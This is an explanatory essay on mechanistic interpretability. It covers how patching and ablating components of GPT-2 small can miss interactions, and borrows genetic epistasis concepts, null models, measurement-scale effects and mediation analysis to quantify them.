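# Interactions between components and the limits of patching neural networks one component at a time

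## Patching, knockouts and the double-mutant test

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts. In the most common experiment, researchers remove or replace what one part computes while the network runs, then measure how much the output changes. They usually treat the size of the change as that part's share in the behaviour. This is sound when the parts contribute independently, but they often interact.

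GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has twelve MLP layers (blocks of artificial neurons). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) disabled these layers one at a time and found that losing any one except the first did little harm to the model's performance on a simple grammatical task. When they disabled the eleven later layers together, the model could no longer do the task. A researcher who ran only the single-layer tests would have wrongly concluded that the task hardly needs those eleven layers.

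Geneticists have faced this problem for more than a century. A yeast cell may survive the loss of either of two genes alone but die if it loses both. To detect such interactions, geneticists build the double mutant and compare it with the two single mutants. Researchers can make the same comparison with the components of a network. A component here is any part that a researcher can intervene on separately, such as an attention head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or a learned feature (a pattern of activity spread over many neurons).

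### How GPT-2 small arrives at an answer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Twelve layers update this vector in turn, each with twelve attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron). At each token, an attention head assigns weights to earlier tokens and brings over information from those with high weights. Only heads carry information between positions, while an MLP transforms the information already at a position.

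No component overwrites the stream. Each one computes an output from the stream's current state and adds it, so the final state is a sum:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\text{heads}} h + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} m$$

Here $x_0$ encodes the token and its position. A rescaling step (layer norm) and a final matrix turn the sum into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A further step converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

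The components are less separable than the sum makes them look. A head's output reaches the logits directly, as one term of the sum, but it is also part of the residual stream that every later head and MLP takes as input. Removing a head therefore changes the outputs of later components too, and most interactions between components arise this way.

### The task and its measure

The standard test case is indirect object identification, or IOI. A prompt reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts, this difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The average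 probability of the right name was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to other continuations.

Logit difference suits a network whose components add their outputs together. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component that adds something to the residual stream also adds something to the logit difference, apart from the distortion of the layer norm. The measure also ignores components that raise both names equally, such as those that only signal that a name should come next. However, an intervention that damages the model can lower the wrong name's score and so look like an improvement.

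A component's effect is the amount by which removing it lowers the behaviour measure. If the logit difference drops from 3.5 to 3.0, the effect is 0.5. A negative effect means the model did better without the component.

### Patching and ablation

Activation patching replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with factual recall. The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the internal activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting the output of one component, such as an MLP layer, with the saved version. If the prediction shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the sentence names. The researcher repeats the second run for every other component of interest.

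A clean prompt is one on which the model shows the behaviour under study, and a corrupted prompt is a variant on which that behaviour changes or disappears. Noising puts a component's corrupted output into a clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the component is necessary. Denoising puts a component's clean output into a corrupted run. If the behaviour returns, the component is sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give different results. If the behaviour needs two components at once, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one restores nothing.

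Which components patching finds depends on the corrupted prompt. In an IOI sentence that begins with John and Mary, changing the later "John" to "Mary" flips the right answer but leaves both opening names in place, so patching finds components that track which name is the answer and its position. Swapping in three unrelated names (Alice, Bob, then Charlie) removes the repetition, so patching finds far more of the components involved. In either case, patching misses components that behave identically on the original and corrupted prompts.

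Ablation, or knockout, removes a component's contribution rather than swapping in a specific alternative. The crudest version, zero ablation, sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy and suspected this was because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average output as if it were a constant. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes the information that varies across the set but keeps what is constant. Their reference set used the same sentence templates with three unrelated names, because an average over real IOI prompts would have preserved the fact that a name repeats, which the task depends on. They also averaged within each template, so that each position had the same grammatical role in every prompt being averaged.

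Resample ablation takes the replacement from a run on another prompt, so it is the same procedure as noising. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer such paired prompts to zero or mean ablation because they let the researcher vary one property while holding others fixed, and because they tend to keep the network closer to its normal states. Every ablation method puts something else in the component's place, so the measured effect depends on the replacement as well as the component.

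### The IOI circuit

A circuit is a set of components and their connections that researchers propose as the cause of a behaviour. They usually test a circuit's faithfulness by knocking out everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit for IOI with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. When they knocked out the other heads but left all the MLPs running, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. This result therefore shows how work is divided among the heads, but provides little evidence about the rest of the model.

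The proposed algorithm finds the names, discards the one that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains. Seven groups of heads take part. In the labels below, the first number is the layer and the second is the head within that layer, both counted from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
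| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same repetition by another route, using what the previous-token heads left behind |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Bring the signal to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (the S stands for subject) |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
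| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over much of the copying when the name movers are knocked out |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to |

Researchers still return to the 2022 analysis of GPT-2 small, though the analysis is old and the model is tiny by current standards. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) gives the reason most relevant to interactions, which is that this is one of the few published circuits whose discoverers knocked out groups of heads together. They found the backup heads that way. The labels in the table can therefore serve as an independent standard for newer methods. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) uses them this way in an analysis of all 45 pairs among ten heads. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026)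 uses the task for practical reasons, including its one-token answer and controlled templates. The paper's accuracy figure of 79.7% is consistent with the earlier 99.3%, which counts only how often one name outscores the other.

The IOI circuit is also well known, so an AI agent that "discovers" it may just be recalling it from its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reprints an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main groups of heads but credits the work to Anthropic, when it was done by researchers at Redwood Research and Berkeley.

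### What geneticists mean by an interaction

In genetics, the wild type is the organism without the mutations under study. A knockout is an organism in which someone has disabled a gene. The phenotype is whatever trait the geneticist observes, from hair colour to disease. Large screens in yeast mostly use fitness as the phenotype, for instance growth rate relative to the wild type.

A single knockout, like a single ablation, is hard to interpret because other components can compensate for the loss. Glazier and Krysan (2020), in *Genetic interaction analysis comes to the diploid human pathogen Candida albicans*, describe a single mutant's phenotype as the effect of the mutation itself, modified by other genes that buffer the loss. Boucher and Jenna (2013), in *Genetic interaction networks*, use compensation among genes, pathways and whole processes to explain why 73% of genes appear not to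 be essential, even though evolution should eliminate unnecessary genes.

The double mutant reveals such compensation. Geneticists predict its phenotype from the two single mutants, assuming the genes act independently, and compare the prediction with the real organism. The interaction is negative if the double mutant is less fit than predicted and positive if it is fitter. The extreme negative case is synthetic lethality, in which each single mutant lives but the double mutant dies. Neither kind of interaction is rare. According to Glazier and Krysan, an average yeast gene takes part in about 100 negative interactions and 65 positive ones.

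These signs refer to fitness. Effects in networks are amounts of damage, so the signs are reversed. When the joint damage exceeds the sum of the single damages, the interaction is positive, although a geneticist would call it negative. All signs from here on refer to damage.

Epistasis is the general word for interaction between genes, and it has had two meanings for most of its history. Cordell (2002), in *Epistasis*, traces the first to William Bateson, who in 1909 used "epistatic" for one gene masking another. Her example is hair colour in mice. At one place in the genome, a variant B makes the hair black instead of white. At a second place, a variant G makes the hair grey, whichever variant is at the first. If a mouse has a copy of G, its coat does not show whether it also carries B. G therefore masks B, but not the reverse.

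R. A. Fisher introduced the second meaning of epistasis in 1918. He used the word for any deviation from additivity, meaning any difference between the joint effect of two variants and the sum of their separate effects. This definition treats the two variants symmetrically, and the size of the interaction depends on the scale of measurement. R. C. Punnett, who reviewed Fisher's paper, noticed at the time that the two definitions differ. Suppose each of two mutations alone reduces a yeast strain's growth by 10%, and together they reduce it by 50%. Neither mutation masks the other, so this is not epistasis in Bateson's sense, but Fisher's interaction is large on an additive scale.

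Geneticists still have to distinguish mechanism from statistics. *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies* separates functional epistasis, which concerns biochemistry inside the cell, from statistical epistasis, which describes a population and changes with how common the variants are. Experiments on neural networks mostly use Fisher's arithmetic, but they average over prompts in a single fixed model instead of over a population. Bateson's sense of epistasis remains useful when one component acts through another and their order is unknown.

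### Four measurements

Testing for interaction in either sense requires the same four measurements of the behaviour: with nothing removed, with A removed, with B removed, and with both removed. Ablating each head of GPT-2 small in turn provides the first three for any pair of heads, but the fourth requires a separate ablation for each of the 10,296 pairs.

*Structure is not mechanism* (2026) examined DNABERT-2, a transformer trained on DNA sequences, and ablated two rows of weights in its MLPs. Ablating each row separately raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by a total of about 0.03, while ablating both together raised it by 2.04. When the rows were only weakened, the joint increase still exceeded the sum of the separate increases, but by just 0.05, so the size of an interaction depends on how strong the intervention is.

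The correspondence between the two fields runs as follows.

| Genetics | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Gene | Component |
| Mutation or knockout | Patch or ablation |
| Fitness, or another phenotype | Behaviour measure, such as logit difference |
| Environment | Prompt distribution |
| Wild type | The model with no intervention |
| Double mutant | A run with both components patched |

Interactions between genes can depend on the environment. Glazier and Krysan report that in the fungus *Candida albicans*, the gene *TEC1* interacts with all five of the other regulators they tested while the cells are attaching to a surface, but with only three once the film of cells has matured. Prompts can matter as much for a neural network. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned the right name a second time ("Mary had a good day"), GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time,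 compared with 0.7% on the ordinary prompts, and the S-Inhibition heads attended to the extra "Mary" too. An interaction measured on the standard templates may not hold on these altered prompts.

The analogy fails in two places. First, networks are easier to experiment on, because a researcher can rerun them exactly and at will. The essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the benefits: there is no recording noise, the neurons have not changed since the last recording, and everyone can study the identical model. Making a double mutant of *Candida albicans* used to take four rounds of genetic transformation, whereas a double ablation takes one more run of the model. The remaining variation in results comes from the choice of prompts and, in resample ablation, the choice of replacements.

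The other difference is that a network's weights do not adapt after the intervention. A mutant organism develops without the working gene, so its cells may have adjusted the activity of other genes, and a strain kept for many generations can acquire further mutations that compensate for the loss. An ablation changes a computation in a network that has already finished training. Later components may respond to the changed residual stream, as the backup name movers do, but their weights stay the same. A double ablation therefore does not show how the network would have developed if it had been trained without the two components.

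## Computing an interaction, and how the measuring scale changes it

The four measurements yield an interaction by subtraction. Write $v$ for the behaviour measure: $v(\varnothing)$ for the intact model, $v(A)$ with component A ablated, $v(AB)$ with both A and B ablated. The effect of ablating a set $S$ is the fall it causes, $E(S) = v(\varnothing) - v(S)$. The interaction is whatever the single effects leave unexplained in the joint effect:

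$$I(A,B) = E(AB) - E(A) - E(B) = v(A) + v(B) - v(AB) - v(\varnothing)$$

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* applies this formula to the early MLPs of GPT-2 small on the greater-than task, in which the model should continue a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Ablating MLP1 lowers the logit difference by 0.374, ablating MLP2 lowers it by 0.517, and ablating both lowers it by 1.107. The single effects add up to 0.891, so the interaction is +0.216 logits.

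The interaction is also the change in B's effect when A is removed, because $E(AB) - E(A)$ is the effect of B once A is gone. MLP2's effect is 0.517 logits in the intact model and 0.733 without MLP1, a rise of 0.216. MLP1's effect also rises by 0.216 when MLP2 is removed, from 0.374 to 0.590. Because the formula is symmetric, we can't use it to tell which component depends on the other.

Bateson's masking is the special case in which ablating B makes no further difference once A is ablated. Then $E(AB) = E(A)$, so the interaction equals $-E(B)$ and exactly cancels B's individual effect. *Quantitative Epistasis Analysis and Pathway Inference from Genetic Interaction Data* (Phenix, Morin and colleagues, 2011) uses this cancellation to separate masking from other genetic interactions.

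### Three or more components

With three components, the interaction between A and B may itself depend on whether C is present. The three-way interaction is the size of that dependence:

$$I(A,B,C) = E(ABC) - E(AB) - E(AC) - E(BC) + E(A) + E(B) + E(C)$$

The pattern of alternating signs continues to any order. For a set $T$ of components,

$$I(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, E(S)$$

where $|T|$ is the number of components in $T$ and $E(\varnothing) = 0$. Mathematicians call this inclusion-exclusion, or the Möbius transform. It has a simple inverse, in which the joint effect of a set $M$ is the sum of the interactions of all its non-empty subsets, counting a single effect as an interaction of order one:

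$$E(M) = \sum_{\varnothing \neq T \subseteq M} I(T)$$

This follows from substituting the formula for $I(T)$ into the sum and collecting the terms that contain each $E(S)$. When $S$ is smaller than $M$, equal numbers of these terms have plus and minus signs, so they cancel, leaving only $E(M)$. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives both formulas for attention heads, using the model's whole vector of logits instead of a single score.

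The equality holds exactly for any data, so it is not evidence that a network is simple. It rewrites $2^n$ measurements as $2^n$ numbers, which helps only if most of the interactions are negligible. A researcher cannot infer that from the low-order interactions alone, because a set can have no pairwise interactions and still have higher-order ones, as Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2016) point out in *The Context-Dependence of Mutations*.

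High-order interactions also take many runs to compute, and the results are noisy. Ten heads require 1,024 runs of the model for each prompt. Each interaction is a sum and difference of many measurements, so their errors can accumulate. In a set of four mutations to a potassium channel that Poelwijk and colleagues analyse, the standard deviation is 0.05 kcal/mol for the unmutated channel and 0.81 kcal/mol for the four-way interaction.

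### OR gates and AND gates

Two idealised cases show what the sign of an interaction can mean. Let the behaviour measure be 1 when the behaviour works and 0 when it fails. In an OR gate, the behaviour works as long as at least one component does. Ablating either of two components alone doesn't change the measure, and ablating both lowers it by 1, so the interaction is $1 - 0 - 0 = +1$. In an AND gate, the behaviour needs every component. Ablating either one alone lowers the measure by 1, and ablating both also lowers it by 1 because it can't fall below 0, so the interaction is $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$.

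| Gate | Each single effect | Each pair's joint effect | All three | Each pair interaction | Three-way interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR, two inputs | 0 | 1 | | +1 | |
| AND, two inputs | 1 | 1 | | −1 | |
| OR, three inputs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| AND, three inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | +1 |

With three inputs, the individual effects and interactions still sum to the joint effect. The OR gate's joint effect of 1 consists entirely of the three-way interaction, while the AND gate's is $3 - 3 + 1$, where the terms are the total of the individual effects, the total of the pairwise interactions, and the three-way interaction. A researcher who ablated every pair of inputs to the three-way OR gate would find no effects or interactions, and might discard three components that jointly produce the whole behaviour.

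The three-way interaction is +1 for both the OR gate, which has redundant inputs, and the AND gate, which needs every input. For pairs, a positive interaction is consistent with redundancy and a negative one with joint necessity. The sign does not distinguish the two for triples, because each added input flips the sign of the AND gate's highest-order interaction while the OR gate's stays at +1.

### Measuring from the intact system or from an average

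Every interaction so far has been measured relative to the intact model. Poelwijk and colleagues contrast this with averaging the interaction over all backgrounds, where a background is any combination of the other components being present or absent. With three components A, B and C, the averaged interaction of A and B is the mean of their interaction with C present and their interaction with C absent.

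For the three-input OR gate these are 0 and +1, so the average is +½. For the AND gate they are −1 and 0, so the average is −½. The average detects the redundancy that pairwise tests on the intact model missed. But the averaged single effects are ¼ for every input of either gate, because each input matters in only one of the four backgrounds. They therefore no longer show whether removing a component from the intact model would have no effect or make it fail.

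The averaged interactions are, up to constant factors, the Walsh-Hadamard coefficients of the behaviour measure. These are the coefficients obtained by coding each component as +1 or −1 instead of 0 or 1 and expanding the measure in products of these codes. The expansion around the intact system resembles a Taylor series, which describes a function near one point, while the Walsh-Hadamard expansion resembles a Fourier series, which describes a function over its whole domain. If all $2^n$ measurements are available, either set of coefficients can be computed from the other. Shapley values also average over backgrounds, but with different weights.

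Measuring a mutation's effect against one background can lead to the opposite conclusion from averaging it over several. In one of Poelwijk and colleagues' examples, a protein domain binds a short peptide, with one mutation in the peptide and two in the domain. With the natural domain, the peptide mutation weakens binding by 2.2 kcal/mol. If the domain carries one or both of its mutations, the peptide mutation strengthens binding by 0.1, 1.5 or 2.2 kcal/mol, depending on which it carries. The average over the four backgrounds is a strengthening of 0.4 kcal/mol, which describes none of them well.

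When mutations in the potassium channel are measured against the natural channel, single effects average 6.9 kcal/mol in size, pair interactions 7.9 and three-way interactions 11.1, and the four-way interaction is 19.1. Averaging over backgrounds reduces the average size at every lower order to less than 2 kcal/mol. The four-way interaction stays at 19.1 because there are no other mutations to average over. The four sites evidently act as a unit, and the lower-order values were large mostly because they were measured from a single variant.

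In most circuit studies, researchers want to know what the components do in the model as it normally runs, and the intact reference measures this. An average over all combinations of ablations would give most of its weight to models with about half their components missing. Poelwijk and colleagues raise the same problem for proteins, where most combinations of mutations would not function and an average over them means little. They suggest averaging only over mutants with up to a certain number of mutations, or over variants known to work. The equivalent for a network is to ablate a few components at a time within a circuit of interest.

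### What counts as no interaction

Subtracting the sum of the single effects assumes that independent damage adds up. Geneticists call such a rule a null model or neutrality function, and they have used several. *Defining genetic interaction* (Mani, St.Onge and colleagues, 2008) compares four for yeast. The table below applies them to an example in which two single mutants each grow at 0.6 of the wild-type rate and the double mutant grows at 0.3. $W_x$ and $W_y$ are the single mutants' growth rates relative to the wild type.

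| Null model | Predicted growth of the double mutant | Value here | Interaction (excess damage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | $\min(W_x, W_y)$ | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| Multiplicative | $W_x W_y$ | 0.36 | +0.06 |
| Logarithmic | $\log_2[(2^{W_x}-1)(2^{W_y}-1)+1]$ | 0.34 | +0.04 |
| Additive | $W_x + W_y - 1$ | 0.20 | −0.10 |

The minimum rule assumes that two damaged pathways each limit growth and that the more limiting one determines the growth rate. The multiplicative rule assumes that a mutation removes a fixed fraction of growth, and the additive rule assumes that it removes a fixed amount. The logarithmic rule multiplies numbers of offspring instead of growth rates. All four give the same prediction if one of the mutations is harmless by itself, so any of them can be used to identify a pair of genes that yeast can lose singly but not together. Their predictions differ most when both single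 mutants already grow poorly.

The choice of rule changes which interactions are found. When Mani and colleagues reanalysed growth data with the multiplicative rule instead of the minimum, they lost about two thirds of the weak interactions that an earlier study had reported for the same gene pairs. At the time, studies using the minimum were the only support for 52% of the 13,901 known yeast interactions in which the double mutant is sicker than expected. The additive rule fails differently, because it can predict growth below zero. It did so for 35 pairs in one data set, and since all of them grew, they all counted as healthier than expected.

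Mani and colleagues choose between rules by assuming that most pairs of genes have no close functional relationship. A good rule should then give most pairs an interaction near zero, and by this test the multiplicative and logarithmic rules do best overall. *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models* states the same criterion. This criterion is harder to apply to a transformer, because every component receives the summed output of all earlier layers and there is less reason to expect most pairs to be independent.

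### Mixing two scales

A multiplicative null model predicts that a double mutant's fitness is the product of the single mutants' fitnesses. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, making the model additive. The consistent measure of a departure from the model is therefore the double mutant's fitness divided by the product, or the logarithm of that ratio. Many geneticists have instead subtracted the product from the double mutant's fitness. *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis* (Chitra, Arnold and Raphael, 2025) calls this the chimeric formula.

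For pairs, the chimeric formula distorts the size of an interaction but not its direction, because if the observed fitness is above the prediction, their difference is positive and their ratio is above one. The distortion can be severe. Velenich and Gore (2013), in *The strength of genetic interactions scales weakly with mutational effects*, note that if both single mutants barely grow, the predicted fitness is close to zero, so even a dead double mutant is only slightly below it. The logarithmic version avoids this problem but gives minus infinity for a dead cell, so lethal pairs must be counted separately.

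For triples, the direction can change too. Write $f(AB)$ for the fitness of a mutant that carries mutations A and B, and so on, with 1 for the wild type. The consistent three-way measure divides the triple mutant's fitness by a prediction from the single and double mutants,

$$f(ABC) \Big/ \frac{f(AB)\, f(AC)\, f(BC)}{f(A)\, f(B)\, f(C)}$$

and a value below 1 means that the triple mutant is sicker than predicted. The chimeric version subtracts a different prediction instead:

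$$f(ABC) - \big[f(A)f(B)f(C) + e(AB)f(C) + e(AC)f(B) + e(BC)f(A)\big], \qquad e(AB) = f(AB) - f(A)f(B)$$

Suppose that each single mutant has fitness 1, each double mutant 0.5 and the triple mutant 0.05. The consistent formula predicts a fitness of $0.5^3 = 0.125$ for the triple mutant. Its actual fitness is 0.4 times that, so it is sicker than expected. In the chimeric formula, each $e$ is −0.5 and the prediction is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, which is impossible because fitness can't be negative. The triple mutant's actual fitness is 0.55 higher than this prediction, so it looks much healthier than expected.

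Chitra and colleagues recomputed 7,957 three-gene interactions from published yeast screens and report that about 12% change sign. Like the original studies, the reanalysis sorts triples into sicker than expected, healthier than expected and ambiguous, and 932 of the 942 triples that change class move into or out of the ambiguous group. The other ten are reversals, all from healthier to sicker. One of them involves *NUP53*, *ASM4* and *NUP145*, three genes for parts of the pore in the cell nucleus.

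The new classification seems better. The 476 triples that are sicker than expected only under the consistent formula have more shared functions and physical contacts than chance would produce, while the 91 that are sicker than expected only under the chimeric formula do not. In simulations with only pairwise interactions, the chimeric formula also produces false three-way interactions. Someone analyzing neural networks would make the same mistake by predicting the effect of a joint ablation on one scale and subtracting on another, for example by adding effects in logits and then comparing the result in probabilities.

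### Logits, probability, loss and KL divergence

Suppose a model's logit for the right name is 4 higher than its logit for the wrong one. Two ablations each lower this difference by 2, and together they lower it by 4, so the interaction is zero on the logit scale. If these two names are the only candidates, the probability of the right name is $1/(1+e^{-d})$ for a logit difference $d$. It falls from 0.98 to 0.88 after one ablation and to 0.50 after both. The ablations therefore lower the probability by 0.10 each and by 0.48 together, which is an interaction of +0.28.

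The sign of the interaction depends on the model's starting logit difference. If it starts at 0, the same two ablations reduce the probability from 0.50 to 0.12 and then to 0.02. Each ablation alone lowers the probability by 0.38 and both together lower it by 0.48, so the interaction is −0.28. The ablations are additive in logits in both cases, but the probability curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that probability exaggerates effects near such a steep threshold and suppresses them elsewhere.

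Loss and KL divergence, two other common measures, behave similarly. Loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability of the right token. KL divergence measures how far the ablated model's next-token distribution is from the intact model's. The results below are for the example that starts at a logit difference of 4.

| Measure | Each ablation | Both ablations | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
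| Fall in logit difference | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Fall in probability | 0.101 | 0.482 | +0.280 |
| Rise in loss | 0.109 | 0.675 | +0.457 |
| KL divergence from the intact model | 0.073 | 0.603 | +0.457 |

The last two interactions match because loss and KL divergence both contain the logarithm of the sum that normalises the probabilities, and otherwise depend only linearly on the logits. When the logits are additive, the linear parts cancel out of the interaction, leaving only the shared logarithm.

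Logit difference is the natural scale for a choice between two known tokens, although the final layer norm can create small interactions even between components that never affect one another. The layer norm divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's spread, so removing one large output rescales all the others. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, gives a reason to look at probabilities as well: they relate the chosen tokens to the rest of the vocabulary.

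Loss is useful for measuring how much worse the model predicts text when no particular wrong answer stands out. The curvature of loss as a function of logit difference matters most when the model starts out confident and right. If the model starts at a logit difference of −4 instead, the two ablations raise the loss by 1.98 each and by 3.98 together, an interaction of only +0.01. Average loss combines both kinds of token, so a positive interaction may come partly from tokens where each ablation alone barely raised the loss but the two together eliminated the model's margin.

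KL divergence can be computed without a right answer and registers any change in the output, but it does not show the direction of the change. Suppose one ablation lowers the logit difference from 4 to 2, another raises it from 4 to 6, and the two cancel. The KL divergences are 0.073 and 0.020 for the separate ablations and 0 for both together, so the interaction is −0.093 even though the effects on the logits are exactly additive. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in logits, so two ablations with the same effect on the logits together produce about four times the divergence of one alone. Gong and colleagues' measure of an ablation's size is also a weighted square of the logit changes, but they apply the Möbius formula to the logits before squaring, which keeps this curvature out of the interactions.

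### Global epistasis

The curve from logits to probabilities is known exactly, but in biology the corresponding curve is usually hidden. Mutations may add up in an underlying trait, such as protein stability, while the experimenter measures growth or brightness, which depends nonlinearly on that trait. The resulting departures from additivity are called global epistasis, as opposed to specific epistasis between particular mutations. *Global epistasis on fitness landscapes* shows that if the curve bends upwards, beneficial mutations have larger effects in fitter backgrounds.

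Sailer and Harms (2017), in *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, simulated five mutations with purely additive effects and passed the sum through a gently saturating curve. A standard analysis of the resulting 32 values found interactions among up to four mutations. One appeared to link mutations one, two, four and five, though the simulation contained no such link.

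Sailer and Harms separate the effects of a curved scale from specific interactions by plotting the observed values against those an additive model predicts. A curved scale makes all the points follow one curve, whereas specific interactions scatter them around it. The method fits that curve, uses it to straighten the data, and then computes the interactions. In a simulation containing both effects, the recovered interactions accounted for 93% of the variance in the true ones, against 24% without the correction.

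Five of seven real data sets had a curved scale. In one, on a bacterial enzyme that breaks down antibiotics, about a fifth of the interactions changed sign after the correction, and two large pairwise interactions that earlier work had considered important for the enzyme's evolution nearly disappeared. Still, interactions of third order or higher remained in all seven sets and explained 12.7% of the variation on average. Sailer and Harms caution that this figure may not be typical, because researchers had published these sets for being interesting.

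The correction depends on how flexible the curve is, since a sufficiently complicated curve would account for every interaction. *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* makes the general point that global curves and specific interactions can substitute for each other, and asks which description is more meaningful. Sailer and Harms recommend the simplest curve that fits. *MoCHI*, a program for analysing mutation data, estimates a flexible curve and specific interactions together instead of one after the other.

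*Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) ablated varying numbers of primary, backup and negative name movers in the IOI circuit. Its additive baseline, which gave each group its own flexible curve from the number of ablated heads to the loss of logit difference, explained 75% of the variance. The study also compared whole groups and found a three-way interaction of 0.32 logits under mean ablation and 0.60 under zero ablation, with confidence intervals well above zero. Curved responses within each group cannot produce an interaction between whole groups, but a curve applied to the sum of the groups' effects could.

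The DNABERT-2 experiment in *Structure is not mechanism* measured effects on loss, where curvature is a greater concern. At half strength, adding the separately measured effects of ten weight rows predicted the effects of new combinations no better than the average of those effects would. An additive model fitted to joint ablations explained 52% of the variance, and one with all 45 pairwise terms explained 89%. This improvement alone does not prove that specific rows interact, since pairwise terms can also fit a curve. But the pair of rows that stood out in the direct double ablation also had the largest pairwise term, which is easier to explain if those two rows interact specifically with each other.

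### Interactions that no rescaling removes

Changing the measuring scale can often explain away the interaction between a single pair of components. Suppose that each single ablation does damage and the double ablation does more damage than either. The intact value is then the highest, the doubly ablated value is the lowest, and the other two lie in between. Stretching the upper or lower part of the scale can make the pair additive, or give the interaction either sign, without changing the order of the values. MLP1 and MLP2 in the greater-than task are such a pair, so their interaction of +0.216 is evidence only to the extent that there are independent reasons for measuring in logits.

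Other interactions remain under any strictly increasing curve, because such a curve preserves order and so cannot turn damage into improvement, or no effect into some effect. If ablating B is harmless while A is present but harmful once A is gone, as in an OR gate, the interaction stays positive on every such scale. In an AND gate, ablating B is harmful while A is present but harmless once A is gone, and the interaction stays negative. The interaction also remains for the peptide mutation that weakens binding to one form of a protein and strengthens binding to another. For two components, some increasing curve removes the interaction if and only if each component's effect stays in the same category (damage, no effect or improvement) whatever the state of the other component.

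The curve has to be strictly increasing, so accuracy doesn't qualify: it stays flat until the preferred answer changes. Suppose the logit difference is 3 and two additive ablations each lower it by 2. The model is still right after one ablation and wrong after both, so by accuracy the two components look like a perfect OR gate. If the logit difference starts at 1, either ablation alone makes the model wrong and the second changes nothing, so the same components look like an AND gate. A score close to its maximum or minimum can cause the same problem. A researcher should therefore check a zero effect on a measure that can still change before treating it as a sign of redundancy.

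The sceptic's task is harder with more than one pair, because a single curve has to make every pair additive. Suppose that patching component A or B alone lowers the logit by 1, and patching both lowers it by 2. Patching C or D alone also lowers it by 1, but patching both lowers it by 3. Any curve that makes the first pair additive leaves an interaction in the second, because the pairs differ only in their joint effect.

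## What a single patch measures: a component's own effect mixed with interaction

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* shows that even the score from a single patch can contain an interaction. During a patch, the rest of the model runs on one of the two prompts, and the component's effect can depend on which one. Noising measures the effect when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt, and denoising measures it when the rest runs on the corrupted prompt. The difference between the two measurements is an interaction between the component and the rest of the model, and for one attention head in GPT-2 small it is more than two logits.

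### Two scores from four runs

The definitions come from causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable (the mediator) and the part that doesn't. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013, dating from 2001) uses the example of a drug that gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. Suppose that a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and recovers only by taking both. The patient recovers on the drug, but giving the drug while withholding the aspirin has no effect on the disease, and neither does giving the aspirin without the drug.

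For a network, the switch from the corrupted prompt to the clean one corresponds to the drug, and a component M corresponds to the aspirin. Write $Y(r, m)$ for the behaviour measure when M's output comes from prompt $m$ and everything around it comes from prompt $r$, with $c$ for clean and $x$ for corrupted. Components after M recompute their outputs in every run. The clean run gives $Y(c,c)$, the noised run $Y(c,x)$, the denoised run $Y(x,c)$ and the corrupted run $Y(x,x)$. From these come three quantities:

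$$\text{NIE} = Y(c,c) - Y(c,x)$$

$$\text{PIE} = Y(x,c) - Y(x,x)$$

$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE} = Y(c,c) - Y(c,x) - Y(x,c) + Y(x,x)$$

The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the damage from noising M. The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the improvement from denoising it. The mediated interaction (INT) is NIE minus PIE, so a noising score is always PIE plus INT.

The rest of the model also has its own effect, the pure direct effect, which is the gain from making everything except M clean: $\text{PDE} = Y(c,x) - Y(x,x)$. The total gap between the clean and corrupted runs is PIE + PDE + INT. In the aspirin example, PIE and PDE are both zero, and INT is the entire recovery. INT is no more attributable to M than to the rest of the model, but a noising score for M includes all of it and a denoising score includes none.

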